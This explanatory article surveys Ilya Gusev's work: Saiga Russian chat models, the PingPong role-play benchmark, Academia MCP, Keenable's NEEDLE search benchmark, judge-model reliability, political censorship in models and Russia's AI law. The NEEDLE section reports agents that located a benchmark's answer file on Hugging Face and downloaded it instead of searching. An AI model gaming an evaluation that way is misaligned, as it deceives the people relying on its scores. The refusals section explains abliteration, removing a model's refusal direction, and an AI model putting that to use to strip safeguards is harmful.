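# Ilya Gusev's Telegram channel "Старший Авгур" on language models

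## What is "Старший Авгур", who writes it and who reads it?

"Старший Авгур" ("Senior Augur", @senior_augur) is a Russian-language channel on the messaging service Telegram. Its author is Ilya Gusev, a programmer and researcher who made Saiga, a family of Russian chat models, and PingPong, a test of how well models play a character in conversation. Both projects concern language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and so generate text. On his profile at GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, Gusev lists @senior_augur as his Telegram channel, along with a separate personal account for messages.

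A Telegram channel is more like a newsletter than a group chat, because the owner posts and the subscribers read. Subscribers can respond with an emoji if the owner allows reactions, and comment if the owner has attached a discussion group. They can also forward a post to another chat or channel, so it may reach many people who never subscribed. A forwarded post normally carries the name of the original channel. Telegram shows a subscriber count for each channel and a view count under each post.

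About ten web searches turned up no individual post from @senior_augur, no forward of one in another channel, no citation on Habr (a Russian site for technical articles) and no subscriber count. Web searches often miss Telegram posts, so this is weak evidence that other people ignore the channel. But without any posts, there is no basis for describing the channel's usual themes or attributing to Gusev an opinion on any particular model release. The public record of his thinking is his code, his papers and the articles he has signed.

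Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most independent developers start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on example requests and answers, so that the model learns to follow instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to train the model to produce answers more like the better one.

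Training of this sort also affects when a model refuses, that is, declines to do what a user asked. Censorship is withholding or slanting answers on a subject to suit a state or company, whether through training or through a filter outside the model. A refusal to explain how to make a poison isn't necessarily censorship, and a model can censor without refusing, for example by describing a massacre but leaving out the dead. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. When the answers are free text, they often have another language model, called a judge model, score them.

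### From Russian verse to Russian chat models

As of November 2025, Gusev listed eight projects on his profile, without dates. They seem to be in reverse chronological order, with language models at the top and poetry at the bottom.

The last entry, rupo, is a library for analysing and generating Russian poems. The entry just above it, russ, finds the stressed syllable of a Russian word. Russian spelling usually doesn't mark stress, and the stress can move when a word's ending changes, so a program must work out where the stress falls before it can produce a line that scans. The next entry, rnnmorph, is a morphological analyser that labels each word of a sentence with its part of speech and grammatical features such as case and gender. Gusev's paper on part-of-speech tagging addresses the same problem, and the method in its title builds a word's representation from its characters. That suits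 Russian, where endings carry much of the grammar and a program constantly encounters word forms absent from its training data.

The projects in the middle of the list deal with news. Gusev wrote purano, in Python, and tgcontest, in C++, which both group news reports of the same event. The name tgcontest and its companion article, "News Aggregator in 2 weeks", suggest a competition entry. A third project, summarus, covers both of the usual approaches to summarisation, with extractive models that pick sentences from the original and abstractive models that write new ones. Five of the seven papers on the profile also deal with news. They include a dataset for summarising Russian news, another for detecting when the event in one headline caused the event in a second, and a study of the "copying mechanism" in headline generation, which lets a neural network copy a word directly from the article.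 This is especially useful for names and figures, which a network may well get wrong if it has to generate them itself. One of his Habr articles on the subject has "Yandex's experience" in its title, which suggests he has worked at or with the Russian search company, though he names no employer on the profile.

The profile's list begins with language models for Russian, under the name rulm. Gusev's Saiga models belong to this stage. He makes them by fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. One version, published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account IlyaGusev, starts from an eight-billion-parameter model by Yandex. The profile is out of date on recent work, with no entry for PingPong (2024), in which one model plays a character, another plays the user and others score the dialogue.

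Gusev has also explained much of this to a general technical audience, mostly in Russian. He has published tutorials on Habr about teaching a neural network to analyse morphology and write verse, as well as a series on automatic summarisation. A lecture on the verse generator is on YouTube. The article that sounds most like commentary is "О «раздутом пузыре» нейросетей" ("On the 'inflated bubble' of neural networks"). The quotation marks around "inflated bubble" may mean that he doesn't endorse the phrase, but the title alone is weak evidence of whether he thinks the technology is oversold.

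### Academia MCP

In January 2025 Gusev started Academia MCP, which gives AI agents tools to search and read scientific papers. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing again. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a shared standard for connecting such models to outside tools. When Academia MCP is running, an application such as Claude Desktop gives the model a list of functions and runs whichever one the model calls.

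The tools listed in Glama's *Academia MCP* cover most of a literature review. An agent can search the preprint server arXiv or the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, and fetch a paper by its identifier as structured text. With two other tools, it can use the index Semantic Scholar to look up which papers cite a given paper and which papers it cites. The agent can also search for datasets on Hugging Face, search the web and read ordinary web pages. Finally, it can fill in a template for the typesetting system LaTeX and compile the result into a PDF.

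Several functions use another language model. One answers questions about a document and another reviews a paper. A few others extract what Gusev calls the "bitflip" of a paper (apparently the accepted assumption that the paper overturns), generate research proposals and score them. These functions require a key for OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, but the paper search works without one. Users can check a citation from Semantic Scholar, whereas a proposal's score is one model's opinion of an idea that a model produced.

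Few people seem to have noticed the project in its first months. At the end of August 2025, it had ten stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Academia MCP* (2025).

### Keenable and the search for search engines

Academia MCP has no web index, so its users must supply an API key from a search company: Exa, Brave or Tavily. Gusev has since started publishing with a company that competes with all three.

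The company is Keenable, which sells web search to AI labs and agent developers. Keenable says on its *About* page that it aims to build the largest independent web index in the world, and SiliconANGLE puts the index at more than 100 billion documents. Accel, one of its investors, names Andrey Styskin as the founder.

In *PingPong*, Gusev (2024) described himself as an independent researcher in Amsterdam. By August 2026 he was probably working for Keenable AI. He has signed two posts on the company's site with Styskin and Matthias Petri, in which the three write as "we" about building its index, and Plushcap (2026) lists one of the posts under that month. Neither byline specifies his role. Keenable is also among the four organisations now shown on his Hugging Face account, but this is weaker evidence, since another of the four is a hackathon and membership does not establish employment.

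The August post also matters because it concerns a way language models spoil the tests people set them. In *NEEDLE*, Gusev, Petri and Styskin describe agents that were supposed to find answers by searching the web but found the benchmark itself. During an evaluation, the agent located the dataset on Hugging Face, downloaded the file with the correct answers and looked up its question, which takes only two short commands. In other runs the model had already learned the answer in training and gave it before searching, so the score measured the model's memory instead of the search engine.

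Their remedy is NEEDLE, a benchmark whose queries change hourly or daily. Some are about breaking news, and others are about company filings, court opinions or obscure names taken from the logs of real agents. Another group asks for a scientific paper from a garbled title or a half-remembered description. For each query, the benchmark compiles an ideal list of the best results that any of the competing engines found, ranked by the benchmark's judge. Each engine's score is a percentage of the ideal list's score. Over one seven-day period, Keenable scored 75%, Exa 74%, Perplexity 59% and Google 53%.

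Readers on the programmers' forum Hacker News soon noticed that Keenable had come first in its own test. The method gives an engine full credit for finding what the others cannot, because each engine's own results go into the ideal, as a reply there explained to a reader who had argued otherwise. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. The code and the queries are public, and daily questions make it difficult to prepare for any single one, but Keenable chose the kinds of question, and a slight bias in that choice could be enough to produce its one-point lead over Exa. Its lead over Google is far larger. On the scientific papers, Gusev and colleagues report that Keenable went from 10 percentage points behind Google on 9 July to 32.8 ahead on 18 August. The search engine may have improved quickly, the team may have worked hardest on what it was measuring, or quite possibly both are true.

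The other post is closer to a claim about how language models behave. In *SELECT the tail FROM the web*, Gusev, Petri and Styskin argue that a model contains excellent answers as well as mediocre ones, and that "alignment training" makes it fall back on the most typical, because the people who rate answers reward familiar text. Preference training does have roughly this effect. They offer two observations in support. GPT-3, given the background of a real survey respondent, answers like people with that background rather than like the national average. A base model, which has had no fine-tuning, plays better chess after seeing a game between strong players than after one between beginners.

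Both observations support the first half of the claim, that the better answer is somewhere in the model and the right context can bring it out. They offer less support for the second half, because neither compares a model before and after preference training. The three only call the narrowing effect "documented". The post also promotes a product called SELECT, which returns a table compiled from many web pages instead of a list of ten links. Its evaluation section describes another case of the cheating that prompted NEEDLE. When Gusev and colleagues ran a rival system by Perplexity on the WideSearch benchmark, they found that dataset downloads from Hugging Face had contaminated 12 of the samples. They blocked access to the site and reran the test, and the scores were lower.

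Gusev put his name to these opinions, so they are better evidence of his views than a guess based on his choice of projects. But he shares the byline with two colleagues, one of them the company's founder, and the text was written to win customers. On his personal channel, he may well express more doubt or write about other things.

### Readers

Machine learning has a large Russian-speaking audience on Telegram. One general channel, ai_machinelearning_big_data, had about 280,000 subscribers in August 2025. It posts short notices about new code and papers, and its size does not indicate how many people follow a single researcher.

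There is firmer evidence about who uses Gusev's work. Another developer, Defetya, has fine-tuned several of the open-weight Qwen models on the Saiga dataset, and *qwen-4B-saiga* on Hugging Face is one of five items in the resulting collection. Someone who trains models on Gusev's data has a reason to follow what he writes, but can download the dataset without subscribing to the channel. Gusev also has two donation links on his GitHub profile, one for people in Russia and one for everyone else, so he evidently expects support from both groups.

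People who build Russian language models also use Telegram to organise their work. Vikhr, another project that makes open Russian models, directs people who want to contribute to Telegram channels. It also maintains a public ranking, *Ru Arena General*, which lists each model's score, margin of error and average answer length. Length is useful to know because judges of free text can favour longer answers. In this community, a channel's readers may include people who train new models or dispute recent results, and a subscriber count would not distinguish them from readers who are just curious.

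Scholars in other fields also use Telegram. The 2025 study *«К людям ради людей»* ("To people, for people's sake") examines Russian-language anthropology channels through interviews with their writers. A channel's author can explain better than anyone why it exists and whom it is for, but may know little about who actually reads it beyond Telegram's counters and the names of commenters.

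## How does Gusev test the behaviour of language models?

Gusev's main test of how models behave is PingPong, in which a model has to play a character through a whole conversation. The model writes all of the character's lines, so if it is playing a medieval monk and its second reply breaks character, its third has to follow from that mistake. Some other role-play tests give the model a prewritten dialogue to continue. A model can do well on those by copying the style of the existing lines, and it never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes.

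A conversation like this has no answer key, and hiring people to chat with every new model would be slow and expensive. Gusev instead has an interrogator model play the user and several judge models score the dialogue. This made it practical to test more than 40 models in English and Russian.

### From character card to score

The model under test, called the player, receives a character card describing the character it should play. The interrogator receives a situation and writes the user's messages to fit it. According to the main text of the April 2025 paper, the interrogator receives only the situation, but the prompt Gusev prints also includes a summary of the character. The summary can make the test harder because it lets the interrogator ask about the character's past or provoke its temper. Without it, the interrogator would tend to ask general questions, which a model can answer with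 a generic personality. Including the summary is probably also more realistic, since people who use role-play apps usually choose the character themselves.

The judges score the dialogue on how well the player's replies fit the card (character consistency), how engaging they are (entertainment value), and how well the player uses the language (language fluency).

In an invented example, the card describes a lighthouse keeper in the 1890s who speaks in short, gruff sentences and has never left his island. The situation is that a bored student wants help with homework. The interrogator first asks how a lens bends light, and the player answers well, grumbling about the hours he spends polishing the lamp. The interrogator then asks how a phone camera focuses. A keeper from the 1890s should be baffled, but the player gives a clear, friendly explanation of autofocus. Most chat models are trained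 to be helpful, and here being helpful makes the model break character.

Suppose two judges score this conversation from 1 to 5:

| Metric | First judge | Second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character consistency | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Entertainment value | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Language fluency | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average of the three metrics is 4. Another player that stays in character throughout (5) and is fairly entertaining (4), but makes several grammatical mistakes (3), would also average 4. The separate metrics are more useful than the average to someone choosing a Russian model, because the two players fail in very different ways. Further fine-tuning on good Russian text might fix the second player's grammar without stopping the first from dropping the role.

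The judges also record refusals, which don't fit neatly into any of the metrics. A judge has to distinguish a player who is acting well, such as a keeper who won't discuss the mainland, from one that has abandoned the role by saying it is an AI and cannot continue. A villain who declines to threaten anyone could be a difficult case. A model's refusal rate also needs to be read alongside its score, because a model may play its characters well when it agrees to but often refuse.

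Gusev also adjusts the ranking to penalise players with long replies, because the judges prefer longer answers and a player could otherwise gain points just by writing more. The adjustment is crude in one respect, since some characters should be talkative, but every player gets the same characters, so none has more reason than the others to write long replies.

### Why 64 conversations are fewer than they seem

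Gusev pairs each of eight characters with each of eight situations once. That gives 64 conversations per model, or at least 2,560 for 40 models. He tests every model on the same 64 combinations, so none can rank higher because it got an easier character.

The 64 conversations are not independent, which weakens the test. If a model is good at playing the lighthouse keeper, it will probably do well in all eight of his conversations. Suppose one model's lead over another varies from character to character with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With eight characters, the standard error of the average lead is at least 0.4/√8, or about 0.14 points. Lowering that minimum would require more characters rather than more situations. On these assumptions, a lead of 0.1 points would be almost no evidence of which model would play a ninth character better.

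Other role-play benchmarks have thousands of characters, but each character added to PingPong requires eight more conversations for every model, which the judges must then read. Adding characters therefore takes more work than in a test that requires only a single reply.

### One judge or several?

PingPong used to have one judge model, which Gusev later replaced with an ensemble. With a single judge, a model can rank higher because its writing style suits that judge. An ensemble reduces the effect of each judge's preferences.

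The paper's comparison of six judge models shows why this was worth fixing, since the winner depended on the judge. The two judges that were versions of Anthropic's Claude ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, while the other four put Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, at the top. The obvious explanation is that Claude models favour their own style, but the Claude judges may have noticed real strengths that the others missed. The rankings alone are not enough to tell which is true.

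Averaging only partly solves this. If one of two judges overrates a model by 0.4 points, the average still overrates it by 0.2. Averaging also doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as a bias toward long or flowery prose.

Gusev compared the automated scores with human annotations and reports "strong correlations across multiple criteria". A correlation measures whether the judges and the annotators tend to rate the same conversations higher or lower. It would not reveal a judge that scores every conversation a point too high, but that hardly matters for a ranking, because every model gets the extra point.

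The rankings are now mainly of historical interest, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B both date from 2024 and several generations of models have followed them. Web searches turned up no newer PingPong ranking. The result for Llama is still striking, since most of the judges in this comparison preferred a model that anyone could download to one available only through a company's service.

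### How far can judge models be trusted?

Later evidence is less encouraging, particularly for Russian. For *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 user queries in Russian, each with two model-written responses. Human annotators compared each pair on ten types of error and then chose the better response overall. Eight judge models evaluated the same responses, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The judges did notably worse in Russian than judge models do in English, and they did worst on fine distinctions. Their rankings of the six models that wrote the responses partly matched the human rankings.

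These were ordinary queries, not role-play, so the result does not transfer directly. But PingPong's fluency metric requires judges to notice flaws in Russian, which is close to what Pugachev and colleagues found to be difficult. A judge that misses a wrong case ending will give full marks to text that a Russian reader would find clumsy. PingPong averages scores over many conversations, so random errors partly cancel out, but averaging will not help if a judge consistently overlooks the same kind of mistake.

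*RP-Bench*, a role-play leaderboard by a pseudonymous developer, poses the most direct challenge. It compares judge models' rankings of 20 models with a ranking based on 2,013 votes by 338 users. The correlation was between −0.31 and −0.07, depending on the judging method. With only 20 models, chance could easily produce values of that size, so the negative sign probably means little. But a negative correlation would be very unlikely if judges and users agreed closely.

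This result may differ from the strong correlations in PingPong because the two groups of people were doing different jobs. Annotators score a conversation against stated criteria, while voters on a public site pick whatever they enjoyed. On *RP-Bench*, large closed models such as Claude Opus and GPT-4.1 led on following rules but did less well with voters, who preferred Gemma 4 26B and models from Mistral and Google's Gemini family. If this pattern is general, more consistent models can be less entertaining, and a score that averages the two qualities will hide the trade-off. But the voters were self-selected and cast only about six votes each, so the result gives reason to doubt PingPong's entertainment metric but doesn't refute it.

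The leaderboard's developer also asked judges to choose between two answers, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. The swap changed 64% of the 168 verdicts. Choosing at random would have changed only about half, so the order of the answers must have mattered more than their content. PingPong avoids this problem because its judges score one conversation at a time.

The simulated user is harder to check. A model playing a bored student is likely to write complete sentences, stay on the subject and answer politely when the conversation gets dull, while a real student might type three words, change the subject or leave. Leaving is perhaps the best single sign that a character is not entertaining, and PingPong has no equivalent of it. The human annotators can confirm that the judges scored the conversations sensibly, but not that real users would have had similar ones, because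 a model played the user in every conversation the annotators read.

### POLLUX and explicit criteria

POLLUX, a Russian benchmark published in 2025, scores free text using a separate set of detailed criteria for each type of task, whereas PingPong applies the same three broad metrics to every conversation.

To find out which tasks matter, its developers began with WildChat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. About 87,000 of its 837,000 sessions were in Russian, containing 270,000 distinct prompts. The developers removed near-duplicates, prompts longer than 200 words and material marked as toxic or unsafe, which left 181,000 prompts. They clustered similar prompts automatically, and specialists in each field turned the clusters into a taxonomy. The benchmark has 35 task types, including creative writing and programming, and 2,100 prompts that experts wrote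 from scratch.

A judge model scores each answer on the criteria for its task and gives a reason for each score. Because the criteria are narrow, a developer can see what went wrong and check whether the judge's reason is true. An entertainment score of 2 in PingPong is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the character was dull, repetitive or merely not to the judge's taste. But narrow criteria also require the judge to make the fine distinctions in Russian that gave the judges in *REPA* trouble. The POLLUX developers responded by training their own judge models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, for this kind of scoring.

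POLLUX better shows whether a model can handle the ordinary requests of Russian users, because its task types come from their real requests. PingPong is better suited to faults that build up over a conversation, such as a model slowly slipping out of character and back into the manner of a polite assistant. PingPong may also reveal more about refusals, because the POLLUX developers removed toxic and unsafe material before defining their tasks, which excluded many of the requests that models are most likely to refuse.

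## How does Gusev train Russian models, and what is known about their refusals?

Gusev also uses PingPong on the models he trains, the Saiga family. For each one, he takes an open-weight model and applies instruction tuning in Russian, then preference training. saiga_yandexgpt_8b, from March 2025, is a good example because enough is public to follow every step.

### From Yandex's model to Saiga

Gusev started from YandexGPT 5 Lite Pretrain, a Yandex model that can only continue a text. If a user types a question, a model like this may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing a quiz.

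Yandex trained YandexGPT 5 Lite in two stages on Russian and English text, according to *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite*, a community post on Hugging Face. The first stage used 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), mostly from web pages. The second used 320 billion tokens of higher-quality text, with more mathematics and educational material, and extended the model's context from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, dates the base model to 21 February 2025 in *yandex/YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-pretrain* (2025) and Gusev's version to 4 March, 11 days later, in *IlyaGusev/saiga_yandexgpt_8b* (2025).

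Gusev's model card lists two Russian datasets, saiga_scored and saiga_preferences, whose names suggest that he used one for each stage of his own training. In instruction tuning, the model is given a conversation with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and it predicts the assistant's reply one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Training lowers the total penalty by making replies like those in the dataset more likely. Gusev used the turn markers of Meta's Llama 3, according to PromptLayer's *saiga_yandexgpt_8b*. Yandex's base model had no chat training, so he could pick any format.

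For an earlier dataset, ru_turbo_saiga, Gusev used self-instruct, in which an existing chat model writes the examples, according to *T-pro 2.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of the Russian model T-pro. This avoids writing thousands of conversations by hand, which would be too much work for one developer, but the new model can reproduce the older one's patterns, including its way of refusing. To train a model with Gusev's code for Saiga 2, which someone has copied to the Russian site GitVerse, a user prepares one file of conversations for training and another for validation, then runs a single command.

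Preference training comes next. Another Hugging Face user converted Gusev's model and kept its working name, which includes "sft_m4_d19_smpo_m3_d38". SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, here the instruction tuning, and SMPO is the preference method. The Vikhr team devised a method with that abbreviation and calls it Simple Margin Preference Optimization in its *Toolkit for Effective LLM Alignment*. PromptLayer expands SMPO as "Supervised Multi-task Policy Optimization", which is almost certainly a mistake.

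The margin is how much more likely the model should be to write the better answer than the worse one. In SimPO, one of the methods that inspired SMPO, an answer's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, multiplied by a constant. Ignoring the constant, suppose the better answer scores −0.8 and the worse one −1.1. The gap is 0.3, and if the target is 0.5, training keeps pushing the two apart. But the model can also reach 0.5 by moving the scores to −1.5 and −2.0, which makes it less likely to write the good answer than before. SMPO discourages this by adding the ordinary instruction-tuning penalty on both answers, so neither can become very unlikely. However, this also trains the model somewhat to write the worse answer. SMPO also changes the target margin on a schedule, which the Vikhr team says keeps the early stages of training stable.

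The finished model scored 4.98 out of 5 for fluency and 4.71 for keeping to the context, apparently on PingPong's Russian leaderboard. A fluency score so high leaves almost no room to tell good Russian models apart. On another test, probably RuArenaHard, different versions scored between 37.5 and 43.1. This range more likely reflects changes in the training than unstable output, which is the explanation given in the digest on Hugging Face.

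### Other versions

Gusev's first Russian chat models date from 2023, and his *Saiga* collection includes versions built on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. Most of the early ones have "lora" in their names, short for low-rank adaptation (LoRA). With this method, the original weights stay fixed and training adds a small correction to each large table of numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. If the correction is the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, only 131,072 entries need training, less than 1% as many.

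Featherless also has pages for *IlyaGusev/saiga_llama3_8b* (2024), *IlyaGusev/saiga_nemo_12b* (2024) and *IlyaGusev/saiga_gemma3_12b* (2025). Together with the YandexGPT version, they show Gusev changing both the starting model and the preference method:

| Saiga version | Date | Starting model | Preference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | Meta's chat model | KTO |
| Nemo 12B | October 2024 | Mistral Nemo, "abliterated" | SimPO |
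| YandexGPT 8B | March 2025 | Yandex's base model | SMPO |
| Gemma 3 12B | April 2025 | Google's chat model, "abliterated" | Unknown |

KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, whereas SimPO and SMPO need pairs of answers. "Abliterated" means that someone has altered the model to stop it refusing. On Hugging Face, Gusev published an intermediate Gemma 3 model labelled "d19". The same label appears in the working name of the YandexGPT version, so he probably used the same instruction data for both. Web searches found no Saiga model later than the Gemma 3 one.

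Gusev's training raises some scores considerably. On Vikhr's *Ru Arena General*, where GPT-3.5 Turbo is set at 50, Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model scores 35.1 and version 7 of the Saiga model built on it scores 67.7. Mistral Nemo scores 50.5, and the third version of Saiga built on it scores 79.9. The Saiga models' answers are 12% and 37% longer than those of the models they were built on, which may have helped with the judge. But version 6 of the Llama-based Saiga scored only 39.2 with answers almost as long as version 7's, so length doesn't explain most of that model's improvement.

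### Does instruction tuning reach a ceiling?

In *Повышение качества адаптации больших языковых моделей* ("Improving the adaptation of large language models", 2024), Mikhail Tikhomirov and Daniil Chernyshev of Moscow State University name Saiga among the models tuned on synthetic instructions. They argue that such models narrowed the gap with the best closed systems but eventually reached the limit of ordinary instruction tuning. For that limit, they cite earlier work on a Chinese version of Llama.

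Their explanation is that open models' knowledge is mostly in English and that the models use it inefficiently in other languages. Training on Russian dialogues can make a model answer in good Russian without helping it connect a Russian question to a fact it learned in English. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev think much of the problem comes from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly for English splits Russian words into many short pieces, most of which mean little on their own.

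Their remedy, Learned Embedding Propagation (LEP), changes how the model reads Russian without repeating its instruction tuning. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The method has four steps:

1. Train a new tokenizer on Russian text, so that common words and endings become single tokens.
2. Give each new token the average of the embeddings of its old pieces. If the old tokenizer cut "самовар" (samovar) into three pieces, the new embedding starts as (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)/3.
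3. Train only the embeddings on Russian text, leaving the other layers of the base model unchanged.
4. Transfer the new embeddings to the chat version of the same model. In the simplest variant, they go in unchanged. In the other two, a linear transformation, estimated by least squares, adjusts them to fit the chat model.

The last step is useful because companies often release a chat model without its instruction data. A developer who retrained the base model on poorer data could easily end up with a worse chat model than the company's. Tikhomirov and Chernyshev applied LEP to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with four kinds of tokenizer, and the results were competitive with Llama 3 8B's own chat version. Further instruction tuning improved them, so LEP can be combined with Gusev's method or used instead of it.

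The two don't always combine well, though. On *Ru Arena General*, an entry that, judging by its name, is Saiga version 7 with LEP applied scored 47.4, about 20 points below Saiga itself. Meta's Llama 3 chat model rose from 35.1 to 47.8 with LEP. Both entries' names also include a reference to "external" inference, so some of these changes may come from differences in how people ran the models.

Using a base model trained on more Russian text should partly address the objection. YandexGPT 5 Lite was trained on Russian and English from the start, so it should be able to use more of its knowledge when asked in Russian. But the published breakdown of its training data is by type of text, such as code and web pages, and doesn't give the share of Russian.

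*T-pro 2.0* describes replacing 34,000 rarely used tokens in the tokenizer of Qwen3, a multilingual Chinese model, with Cyrillic ones. This cut the average number of tokens per word in eight languages written in Cyrillic from 3.63 to 2.71, so the model needs less computation to process the same text. In a smaller experiment, the new tokenizer raised the score on MERA, a set of Russian tests, only from 0.560 to 0.574. The change therefore seems to improve efficiency more than quality.

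Benchmark results are mixed on whether training on more Russian text helps. GigaChat 2 Max, from the Russian bank Sber, belongs to a family of models pretrained with a focus on Russian. It beats Qwen3-32B on MERA, 0.67 to 0.582, but loses to it on ruMMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, 0.649 to 0.677. The two models also differ in much more than the amount of Russian in their training data. Gusev's own pair of "d19" models offers a fairer comparison, but Gemma 3 has 12 billion parameters to YandexGPT's eight billion and had already been through Google's chat training.

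### Refusals in the Saiga models

Gusev's clearest known choice about refusals was to build the Nemo and Gemma 3 versions on abliterated models. To abliterate a model, a developer gives it requests that it refuses and harmless ones that it answers, records its internal activity as lists of numbers, and averages the lists for each set. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. With r scaled to length 1, the developer replaces each relevant table of weights W with W − rrᵀW, which stops that table from adding anything along r. For Gemma 3, Gusev used a model already abliterated by another developer, mlabonne.

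Abliteration doesn't separate safety refusals from political ones. If a model refuses both kinds of request in much the same way, removing the refusal direction may make it answer both. Abliteration can't restore facts that were missing from the training text or correct slanted answers that the model already gave without refusing.

Starting from an abliterated model also doesn't determine how often the finished Saiga refuses, because refusals in the fine-tuning data could teach it to refuse again. Gusev may have chosen such a model so that villains would stay in character, or to reduce refusals of harmless questions. No post of his on refusals or censorship turned up, and his model card for the YandexGPT version covers only the data, the licence and how to run the model. None of this shows which requests he thinks a model should refuse.

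Whether Saiga could inherit political censorship depends on where the original developer put it. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt*, an article about Russian AI regulation, describes three places:

- **Training text.** A developer can leave out a subject before pretraining. Saiga would inherit the gap, whichever version of the model Gusev started from.
- **Fine-tuning.** A developer can train a chat model to avoid or slant an answer. Saiga could inherit this from a chat model, but Yandex's base model had not been through that stage.
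- **Output filter.** A separate program can block an answer after the model has written it. A filter on a company's service doesn't come with the downloaded weights.

Yandex's assistant Alice is an example of the last kind. When someone asks about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a bestselling novel caught up in Russia's campaign against "LGBT influence", Alice usually declines, saying it doesn't know enough. According to T-invariant, indirect questions can get it to begin a substantive answer before the filter intervenes. The refusal is therefore censorship, and the excuse is false. Saiga's YandexGPT version can run on a computer with 9 GB of free memory, where filters on Yandex's servers can't affect it. Whether Yandex removed such subjects from the training text is unknown.

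### GigaChat and Qwen on political questions

An informal test of other models gives some idea of how politically slanted a model's weights themselves can be. The tester had Claude write 21 politically sensitive questions about Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine, then asked GigaChat 3 those questions in English and Russian. Qwen3 was asked a similar set about China in English and Chinese. GPT-4o answered both sets for comparison, and Claude analysed the replies.

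| Model and subject | Language | Refusals | Replies biased toward the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 on Russia | English | 2 | None reported |
| GigaChat 3 on Russia | Russian | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 on China | English | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3 on China | Chinese | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-4o on Russia | English | None reported | 1 |
| GPT-4o on Russia | Russian | None reported | 3 |
| GPT-4o on China | English | None reported | 4 |
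| GPT-4o on China | Chinese | None reported | 9 |

Qwen slanted nearly all its answers, but counting only refusals would have made GigaChat look slightly more censored than Qwen. In Russian, GigaChat refused three questions but was no more biased than GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave nine biased replies in Chinese, which is odd for an American model. It may have learned official phrasing from Chinese text, or Claude may have been a strict judge.

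The difference between 3 and 19 is too large to be due to chance, but the two sets of questions were different, and the Chinese set may have been more provocative. The same model wrote the questions and judged the replies. The tester ran GigaChat's weights directly, so the results don't reflect any filter on Sber's public service. Such a filter seems to exist, because *Ru Arena General* lists GigaChat Max at 90.0 without its filter and 86.7 in its default form. The test covered a preview of GigaChat 3, and MERA now lists a newer flagship, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra.

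### Russia's AI law

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed a law on supporting AI development in its second and third readings on 8 July 2026, the legal news agency RAPSI reported. The law would regulate large models and create two official categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. *Izvestia* reported the next day that it would take effect in September, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027, if the upper house approved it and the president signed it. Web searches did not turn up confirmation that he had signed it.

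An earlier draft would have required developers of sovereign models to fine-tune them to reinforce "traditional values", a list that included patriotism, service to the Fatherland and a strong family. It would also have made a developer liable for an illegal answer if they knew, or should have known, that the model could produce it, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. T-invariant pointed out that Yandex and Sber could probably prove they had taken such measures, but small open-source developers might not have the resources to do so.

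Those clauses may not be in the final law. In June the government cut the bill to 13 articles and limited it to models with more than a billion parameters, according to ServerNews. CNews still connected the law with "spiritual and moral values" in its July headline, and *Izvestia* mentioned ethical norms, so the final text probably includes some requirements for models' answers. It is unclear how specific these requirements are, or whether they apply to models outside the two official categories.

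Every model in Gusev's *Saiga* collection is above the size limit. The versions based on Gemma and Mistral would have been unlikely to qualify as sovereign under the earlier draft, which required developers to assemble the training data and train the model in Russia. Interfax reported on 25 June that the bill also let the government decide where people may use only sovereign or national models. If that provision is in force, Saiga could lose some of its Russian users even if its answers stay the same.
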